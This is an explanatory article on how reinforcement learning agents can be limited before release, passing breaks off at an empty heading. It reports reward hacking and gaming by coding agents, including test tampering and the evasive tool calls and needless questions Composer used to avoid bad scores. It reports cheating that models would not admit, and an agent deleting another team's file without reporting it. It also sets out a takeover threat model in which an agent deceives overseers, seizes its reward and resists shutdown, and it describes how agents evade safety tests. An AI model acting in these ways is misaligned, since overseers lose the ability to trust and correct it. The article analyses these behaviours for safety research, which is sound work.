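# Limiting reinforcement learning agents before deployment, and what it costs in usefulness

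## What can be limited in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the actions it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers long used the method mainly for games and robots, but they now also use it to turn language models into agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should limit these agents before release by changing particular parts of the training process, so that the agents optimise less hard, plan less far ahead, take fewer kinds of action, or only give advice. Critics reply that a limited agent is worth much less, and that its developer will lose out to rivals who don't limit theirs.

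### The training loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It chooses actions using a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems, a neural network computes this probability. Training runs the agent through many attempts, compares their results, and adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in the better attempts more probable.

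"How well" refers to the return, the total reward from the present step onwards. Designers usually discount later rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the agent's horizon, meaning how far into the future the consequences of an action count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 1/(1−γ) steps as a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps and γ = 0.9 to roughly 10. A reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps 37% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003% at γ = 0.9. If a task naturally ends after T steps, that also caps the horizon, and designers can leave γ at 1.

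### Language models in the role of policy

Today's agents consist of a language model and a "harness" of ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools it selects, and feeds the results back to it in a loop (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Suppose a company uses such an agent to maintain its billing software. The state is everything in the code repository and on the test machine, though the agent sees only what it has opened so far. An action is a tool call, such as opening a file, changing lines of code, or running the tests. An episode starts with a bug report and ends when the agent hands over its changes.

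The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Composer 2, a commercial coding model, is trained. Each round samples a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times in a close copy of the environment that customers use, scores the attempts, and updates the weights. The score depends on whether the code is correct and succinct and follows good engineering practice. Long attempts exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so it writes summaries along the way. The final reward applies to everything in the chain, including the summaries, so a good early summary is rewarded for a success hundreds of tool calls later.

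*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes older reinforcement learning for chatbots as a decision problem with one step (T = 1), in which the model receives one prompt, gives one reply and gets one score. Agents act over multiple steps (T > 1), and besides writing text, they can make tool calls that can change their surroundings.

### Proxy rewards and the boat race

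The reward has to be something a computer can calculate. What designers want seldom is, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates their goal. The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the points, assuming that they would reflect success in the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found a secluded lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

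Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. The learning algorithm had worked as intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the fault to the points for targets, which made circling the best policy instead of racing. It also explains that a better algorithm can make things worse because it finds the loophole, while a weak one may never find it and so ends up closer to what the designers meant. Optimisation pressure is the general term for how strongly training or search pushes an agent towards the highest-scoring behaviour.

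For the billing agent, the obvious proxy is whether the tests pass, but tests have loopholes too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that one of the team's own models, working on tasks from real software projects, searched for a ready-made solution in 4.32% of attempts, such as the fix the project's developers had written. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so a reward based on passing would tend to reinforce the behavior. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, in an environment the team had already hardened against some shortcuts.

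A perfect proxy is probably unavailable. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. The proof doesn't establish whether a given agent will reach such a policy, which depends partly on how strongly training optimizes the proxy and on what the agent can do.

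### Five limits on a software agent

OpenAI's own suggestions for the boat included having the agent imitate people, since nearly everyone who plays tries to finish. A milder version keeps the reward but charges the agent for straying from a base policy, a trusted or human-like pattern of behaviour. Training then maximises

expected return − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy and β sets the price. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the agent takes. It is zero for an agent that behaves exactly like its base policy. An action that the agent now takes a hundred times more often than the base policy would adds about 4.6 to the average each time it occurs. If the billing agent's base policy imitates the company's engineers, who almost never rewrite a test to make it pass, then rewriting tests becomes expensive even where it scores well.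 KL penalties are common equipment, and the Cursor Research Team uses one to regularise the training of Composer 2. As a safety limit, the penalty would have to be high enough to give up some reward. Developers can also reduce optimisation pressure by ending training early, or by building a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better actions instead of taking the single best.

How far ahead the agent looks depends on γ, on where an episode ends, and on when the score arrives. The company could score each bug fix an hour after the agent hands it over, or score the agent on the health of the billing system a year later. The yearly score rewards restructuring messy code now so that later repairs go faster. It would also reward leaving the code in a form that only the agent can maintain, if staying in charge leads to higher scores. The hourly score encourages neither. A short horizon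 would not have stopped the boat from circling in the race, because circling earns points within seconds and finishing the course takes longer.

An agent's action space is everything it can do, including the tools, accounts and networks it can reach. Composer 2 can read and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and search the code and the web. A shell command can do almost anything its account is permitted to do, so permissions matter more than the number of tools. The billing agent might work on a copy of the repository, with no customer data, no internet connection, and no key for releasing code to the live system. The Qwen Team sets similar limits during training. It removes later entries in a project's history, which may reveal the fix, and cuts network access for tasks that don't need it. The team reports that these steps alone are not enough, because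 as policies improve, they can still find shortcuts that are hard to anticipate.

A stricter limit removes the agent's ability to act, leaving an advisory system that only predicts, explains or recommends. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the agent keeps its text outputs, which do not directly change anything outside it, and loses the actions that do. The billing agent could still diagnose a fault and write a repair, but an engineer would have to decide whether to apply it. The amount of protection depends on how carefully the engineer reviews the repairs, because applying them all unread gives the agent back most of its powers.

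The developer also chooses whether the agent keeps learning after release. Cursor continues to train its coding agent, Composer, on customers' use of it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning customers' reactions into rewards and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison test, the agent's edits survived in the customer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. But Composer also learned to hack its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking needless questions, since code it never wrote could not be penalized. Staff found both habits and corrected the reward.

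Freezing the network's weights at release would prevent habits like these from developing while customers use the agent, but it would also forgo the improvements that further training could bring. It would not stop all learning. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a growing share of learning now happens while a model is in use. A billing agent that keeps notes from one job to the next continues to change even when its weights are frozen, so a company that wanted a fixed agent would have to limit the notes as well.

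### Limits set beforehand and monitoring afterwards

A developer sets all of these limits before the agent starts work. Monitoring happens later, when a person or another program watches the working agent and steps in if something looks wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this division, in which training is meant to produce a model with the right aims, and system-level measures such as monitoring and access control are meant to prevent severe harm if training fails. The paper groups access control with monitoring because both operate while the agent runs. For restraint before release, however, access control belongs with the limits, since the developer sets the permissions in advance.

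Unlike monitoring, withholding access doesn't depend on anyone spotting the danger. If the billing agent has no key to the live system, nobody needs to catch it trying to use one, whereas a monitor must catch the attempt in time to prevent harm. But monitoring restricts the agent less, because the agent keeps its full range of action until something raises an alarm. Shah and colleagues note that feeding a monitor's verdicts back into training may teach the system to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

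### Why bounded optimality is something else

Every agent runs on a finite computer, so in one sense every agent is limited already. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave that sense a precise form. The older ideal of perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which no real machine can deliver in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it needs 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask for the best program instead of the best action. Given a machine M, the set L of all programs that M can run, and an environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

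l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

where V measures how well the program performs. Such an agent "behaves as well as possible given its computational resources".

Bounded optimality is still all-out optimisation, within the limits of the agent's computer. A deliberately limited agent passes up actions that its computer could find and that would score higher. On a faster machine, the best program scores at least as well as before, and if the score is a flawed proxy, it may exploit the flaw more thoroughly. An agent under a strict KL penalty stays close to its base policy on any machine. Bounded optimality therefore offers no protection against reward hacking. If performance is measured in points, a bounded-optimal boat circles the lagoon once its computer is powerful enough to find that strategy. Herbert Simon's "satisficing", in which a decision-maker searches until some option reaches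 a preset level and then stops, looks more like a deliberate limit. But Simon proposed it because real people and firms have limited time and powers of deliberation, not because they might be pursuing the wrong score.

### Measuring usefulness

A company that limits its agent may lose task success, speed, money or range of uses. Of these, developers most often publish figures for task success. For example, Composer 2 scores 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repair tasks, and 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark. The two benchmarks test different things. The Cursor Research Team found that the median task in its own set requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public sets, and has a much vaguer description. A horizon limit that has no effect on ten-line repairs could make the agent much less useful for larger jobs.

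Reward hacking also distorts the success rate. When the Qwen Team screened out badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's attempts for shortcuts, the rate of tasks resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate resolved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so counting only passes would have made the change look like a loss even though the agent legitimately resolved about half again as many tasks.

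Speed and cost are easier to compare. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 took 6.7 minutes per task on one index of coding agents, while Claude Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes at medium reasoning effort and 17.7 at maximum. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer in its fast mode and $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. For an advisory system, these figures omit the largest item, the time an engineer spends reading the advice and carrying it out.

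The range of tasks an agent can do is the hardest to measure. Besides repairing code, customers use Composer 2 to answer questions, write plans, fix version-control problems and monitor long-running jobs. A billing agent without access to the live system might fix as many bugs as before but be unable to notice that the overnight invoices had failed to go out. Bug-fixing benchmarks would not measure that loss.

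## The case for limiting how strongly an agent optimises

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to accept some loss of usefulness. It argues that no designer can specify a reward precisely enough for an extremely capable agent to maximise it safely, but that an imprecise reward can still be useful if the agent maximises it less hard. The argument covers consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome an agent brings about, and not objectives that score the actions themselves, such as training an agent to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is more tempting because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

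### The model and its two baselines

In the model, a true reward r* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to what the designer wants. An outcome is an entire history, which for a coding agent would include every future request, log and test result. The agent never sees r*. It receives a proxy reward r̂, learns exactly how its environment works, and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that lack information.

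An agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes can achieve an average value of at most V₀, the "contemporary value". For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which helps nobody and does little harm. V₀ is therefore treated as the value of the world before anyone deploys an agent.

The other agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, such as the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. A superintelligent robot with that goal would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest. The best average available this way is called the "primordial value", V̄, and is expected to be close to zero and far below V₀.

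Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which the designer can set anywhere from slightly above V̄ up to V₀. A catastrophe in this formal sense could be only slightly worse than having no agent. It is a disaster in the ordinary sense only if a world optimised for an arbitrary goal would be disastrous, which the robot example makes plausible but which is an assumption in the mathematics.

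The authors' practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages become rarer, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, since it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The utility could rule out this trick once somebody had thought of it, but the authors think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

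### How many bits a safe reward needs

Theorem 1 turns that worry into a quantity. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then, under assumptions discussed below,

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. A designer who sends a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right side, Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here between two such coins. The term σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises an unrelated reward. The attainability, p, is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried.

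The simplest case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Suppose also that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, so an agent acting blindly does well. Then V₀ is 0.9, V̄ is 0.01, and a threshold of 0.5 lies between them.

The proof sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which the agent will be able to reach. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to work in all of them. A proxy with no information ranks a safe outcome first in 1% of the groups. To reach the threshold, it must do so in half of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% in one group takes at least

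0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

so a million groups need about 2.3 million bits. The general form of Theorem 1 also allows for negative rewards, which is the purpose of σ̄/2, and it gives a looser minimum of about 1.1 million bits for the same numbers.

A file of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. If the designer conveys preferences by picking the better of two outcomes, each answer carries at most one bit, so the job takes at least 2.3 million answers. That is expensive but not absurd for a large developer. The figure changes in direct proportion to the number of groups:

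| Attainability of an outcome | Minimum information in a safe reward | File size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

The rarity of safe outcomes matters less, because it affects the minimum through a logarithm. At an attainability of one in a million, the minimum would rise only from 2.3 million bits to 9 million if one outcome in a million were safe instead of one in a hundred.

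Marklund and colleagues do not measure attainability for a real agent. They suggest that a coding agent might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes, and that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, which would make the total prohibitive. But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than a full description takes. If 1% of outcomes are safe, picking one out takes fewer than 7 bits. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of eight trillion were safe. Safe outcomes may be that rare among raw histories, since almost every random sequence of data is noise. But the argument then depends on extreme rarity as well as low attainability, and the theorem establishes neither.

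### Independent rewards and a fixed objective

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would then have learned nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Human preferences have far more structure than this, and neural networks are useful largely because they generalise from one case to similar ones.

The authors accept this limitation and respond with Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into cells so that an agent that knows the value of one outcome knows the value of every other in the same cell. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell. If cells are large and easy to reach, p approaches 1 and the toy case needs only about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme version,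 where each action's result is certain and a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so generalisation doesn't reduce the number of bits needed.

That reply depends heavily on the extreme version. Suppose instead that a cell holds a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The probability that the agent can reach at least one is then about 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real environments presumably lie between these cases, and the paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem also treats the designer's wishes as independent of what is attainable, although much of what people value already exists.

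Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, which they agree is a poor way to work. An agent that keeps updating its objective could receive feedback on its actions, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and find evidence of what people want in its surroundings. They don't establish when such updating would prevent a catastrophe. Cursor's staff twice repaired the reward for Composer after customers had begun using the model. That worked because the bad behaviour was visible and did limited damage, whereas the grid operator might have no clear evidence of a faulty objective until the blackout.

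The agent in the theorem also maximises its proxy exactly. Developers usually stop training before that point and release a network with frozen weights. The paper acknowledges that such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective once it is in use, and leaves open when it would be safe. This narrows the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from today's industrial pipelines, because they may apply to the objective but not to the network trained on it.

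### Goldilocks' Law

Theorem 3, which the authors call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is not free to maximise. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best of the uninformed policies. This is the KL penalty from the previous section with λ in place of 1/β, so a higher λ means more optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks a policy blindly and earns V₀. As λ increases, the probability of each policy grows or shrinks according to its proxy reward:

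P(π) ∝ P₀(π) · exp(λ · expected proxy reward of π)

According to the theorem, for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a λ above zero for which the agent earns more than V₀. This requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. A designer who can say very little about what they want could therefore still benefit from having an agent.

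The proof concerns the effect of raising λ slightly above zero. It uses a proxy reward that is a weak copy of the true reward plus random noise, r̂ = ηr* + w. The noise is unrelated to the true reward, so it cancels out on average, leaving only the effect of ηr*. The agent's expected true reward therefore rises at an initial rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. With two equally likely starting policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η at 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so the expected true reward starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ.

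The theorem guarantees only that the constrained agent does better than V₀, so the improvement can be tiny, even though Marklund and colleagues describe the outcomes as valuable. The proof also depends on choosing a convenient proxy and the right λ. A real proxy may have errors related to the true reward, as the points in the boat race did, and for such a proxy the theorem does not guarantee that even slight optimisation pressure helps.

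The proof also doesn't show how to find a good λ. The expected proxy reward never falls as λ rises, even after the true reward has started to decline, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot detect the decline. Finding the λ at which the true reward peaks requires some other measure of what the designer wants.

The idea of limiting optimisation predates these theorems. In support of constraining capabilities, Marklund and colleagues cite Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's 2022 analysis of how misspecified rewards lead agents to fail. On ending training early, they cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study from the same year of what happens as optimisation pressure on a proxy increases. The newer paper adds a set of conditions under which an unconstrained agent must do badly and a constrained one can do well.

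### Goodhart's law and the unknown breaking point

Marklund and colleagues present Theorem 1 as a formal version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same law to argue for limiting optimisation, but without counting bits.

Maier and colleagues begin with two gaps between what a developer wants and what training produces. The first is between the objective and the trained model's behaviour, and it would exist even if the objective were perfect. A finite network cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data differ from the conditions it will be used in, and training ends before it finds the best available weights. They use the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the common belief that a trained model optimises its objective, and they argue that these errors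 make it false in practice. The second is the familiar gap between the objective and the developer's intent.

Together, these gaps make a model's measured score differ from its true value. Whether this error matters depends on how large it is among the highest-scoring models. Suppose a company trains many candidate agents and releases the one with the best score, where each score is the agent's true value plus an error. If values and errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of any extra score reflects true value, however many candidates the company tries. But if the errors have a much heavier tail, meaning that huge errors occur far more often than huge true values, the top scorer among many candidates almost certainly ranks first because of a huge error, and its true value will be close to average.

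Maier and colleagues draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which cover particular families of probability distributions and distinguish three effects of optimising a proxy further. In "benign Goodhart", further optimisation remains useful. In "weak Goodhart" it becomes useless, and in "strong Goodhart" it makes outcomes worse, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves out many dimensions of human preferences and the error can grow along any of them.

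A heavy tail alone would not make the selected agent worse than average. If errors are independent of true value, a candidate chosen for its high score has an expected true value at least as high as that of one picked at random. The expected value can fall below average only if errors tend to be larger where true value is lower, as they are in the boat race but not with every flawed reward. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, an informed agent with an arbitrary goal already does far worse than an agent that knows nothing, so a proxy only has to become uninformative to cause a catastrophe.

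Maier and colleagues then turn to loss of control. They rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation, gaining resources and resisting modification are useful for almost any goal. They argue that under strong optimisation, agents will tend to resist correction, and that beyond some level of capability people will no longer be able to stop them. Developers cannot locate either that level or the Goodhart breaking point in advance, so Maier and colleagues conclude that optimisation must be limited. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. Other researchers would go further and ban long-term planning agents.

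The last step needs another premise. A safety margin is a distance from a known danger, and if nobody knows where the breaking point is, nobody can tell whether a particular limit stops short of it. The same reasoning would support a limit so strict that the agent was useless, and it could not show that a looser one was safe. It does support stopping early as a precaution, if the harm beyond the breaking point is permanent and the loss of usefulness is modest. But the paper does not estimate that loss, and the permanence of the harm depends on instrumental convergence, which the paper notes some critics dispute.

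A developer who can't locate the breaking point in advance may still be able to notice it during training. Even without a formula for good software, a developer can inspect samples of it, as the Qwen Team did when it separated hacked solutions from legitimate ones. Inspection could show when the score and the real quality begin to diverge. It would fail if the agent concealed what it was doing, or if the first serious failure were irreversible, so Maier and colleagues' argument is most persuasive for agents capable of either.

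### Does more training produce reward-seekers?

Both arguments are more worrying if training produces agents that pursue their scores. An agent might instead learn habits that earned high scores in training, without learning to look for new ways to earn them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests language models from OpenAI for reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

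Such a model is hard to identify, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore tested models that had been taught that the grader and users want different things. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, and the other copy read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks, and the difference in style between the copies' code measured how far the model sided with the grader over users. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. As a check, the researchers applied the method to models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On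 short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favour the grader increased as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

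Another test forced the model to choose between completing a task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

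This is the most direct evidence that more optimisation makes an agent more attentive to its score, since it compares one model with itself. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and the paper's claims cover only the kinds of task tested. The model also had no safety training, so it is unclear whether a developer could keep the extra capability while preventing the reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary methods would be enough. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets full marks, so further training has nothing to penalise.

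The effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This was a small course project on a different model, so it can't overturn the o3 results, but it is evidence against the idea that any substantial amount of such training produces reward-seekers.

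The variety of training tasks may explain part of the difference. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which an agent can earn reward either through behaviours suited to particular tasks or by reasoning about reward itself. Reasoning about reward works on every task, so it gains more from a diverse set of tasks. Even if it is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end of training in the model if the tasks are diverse enough. If real training works this way, a developer who limits only the amount of optimisation could miss an important cause of reasoning about reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to test such explanations by quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them across training runs.

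### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Among released agents, the more capable ones do not consistently cheat more. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan tested 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, among the most capable models available to the public, had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case that Gray Swan counted as cheating, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

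These results are evidence against the view that today's most capable agents cheat the most, and they suggest that a developer's choices in training can matter more than capability. But the models differ in their developers, data and safety training as well as in how strongly they were optimised, so we can't tell from the ranking what would happen if OpenAI trained Astra harder on the same rewards. The o3 experiment is closer to a test of that question, and its results point the other way. A low rate of cheating also doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which applies to agents capable enough to find the best policy for their proxy and includes no estimate of when agents will become that capable.

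Reward-seeking would also make low rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that works out what its evaluators want may do well on a safety test for that reason alone. They found models that recognised the study's scenarios as tests and chose the answer that would look best. Good scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety, though they are not evidence of bad motives.

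Measured rates of cheating vary greatly with the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, often by looking up a published solution, and only one model never cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% when only honest solutions were counted. The strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models a warning increased it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught cheating in all five leading models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

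How an agent behaves alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who sets the limit on optimisation by testing agents one at a time could therefore set it too high for agents that share their work.

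## The case for systems that advise instead of long-term planning agents

An agent under less optimisation pressure still chooses actions for their effects on the world. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that governments forbid the most capable agents of this kind, which they call long-term planning agents. The term covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon, but a program that searches for plans without reinforcement learning would also qualify.

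### Why an agent might remove its overseers

The people running a reinforcement learning agent can withhold its reward by giving it a bad score, changing how it is scored or switching it off. An agent that maximises reward over a long period would do better if nobody could do this. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has a strong incentive to deceive people and remove their control over its reward if it gets the opportunity. They extend the argument to long-term planners in general, in line with the idea of instrumental convergence.

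On the Center for AI Policy Podcast (2024), Michael Cohen listed the assumptions behind this conclusion, which he had worked out earlier with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They assume that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information whenever the expected benefit outweighs the downside. It does not rule out in advance that tampering with the machinery that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and it loses little by experimenting. Finally, it has some way to take control of human infrastructure. Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably take control and set its reward to the maximum. After that, it could gain only by making interruption less likely, and because the probability of interruption never reaches zero, it could always use more energy to reduce it. He considers human extinction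 a likely side effect.

A simplified calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points per step under human control. A takeover requires a hundred steps of preparation without reward, then succeeds with probability p and brings 1 point per step for ever, while failure brings nothing. With discount factor γ, the attempt pays if

p · γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.8

At γ = 0.99, γ¹⁰⁰ is 0.37, so even certain success would not be worth the wait. At γ = 0.9999, γ¹⁰⁰ is 0.99, and the attempt is worthwhile if p exceeds about 81%. At the same γ, an agent that already earned 0.99 points per step would need to be almost certain of success. A high reward therefore weakens the incentive, but it does little to restrain the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, which are so capable that they could hardly fail.

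The argument also requires an agent that picks actions because it expects them to bring reward. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that got their strength from imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and the o3 experiments suggest that it can make a model more attentive to its grader, though this falls far short of seizing control of the grader. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but he objects that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control and reliably wouldn't.

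### Why safety tests may not settle the matter

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, explains why it is hard to test before release whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape control. Testers can't safely offer it a real opportunity. They could stage a false one in a sealed environment, but Cohen expects this to work only until an agent recognises the test. Such an agent could infer that its developer releases only agents that pass, which gives it a reason to behave well whatever it would do later. Years of successful tests on less perceptive agents would not reveal this problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adds that an agent could also act harmlessly until a fixed date by which it would already be in use.

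Failing a test would still be strong evidence of danger. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to evade detection. So people can evidently catch dangerous behaviour in agents that are not yet good at hiding it.

Cohen also doubts that AI systems could do the supervising. One of OpenAI's plans was a chain in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. Cohen argues that if the overseers are reinforcement learning agents, a strong agent that took control could set all their rewards to the maximum, and people could never offer them more. He is more hopeful about a chain of systems that imitate people, which would work much like a human organisation.

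### Defining "sufficiently capable"

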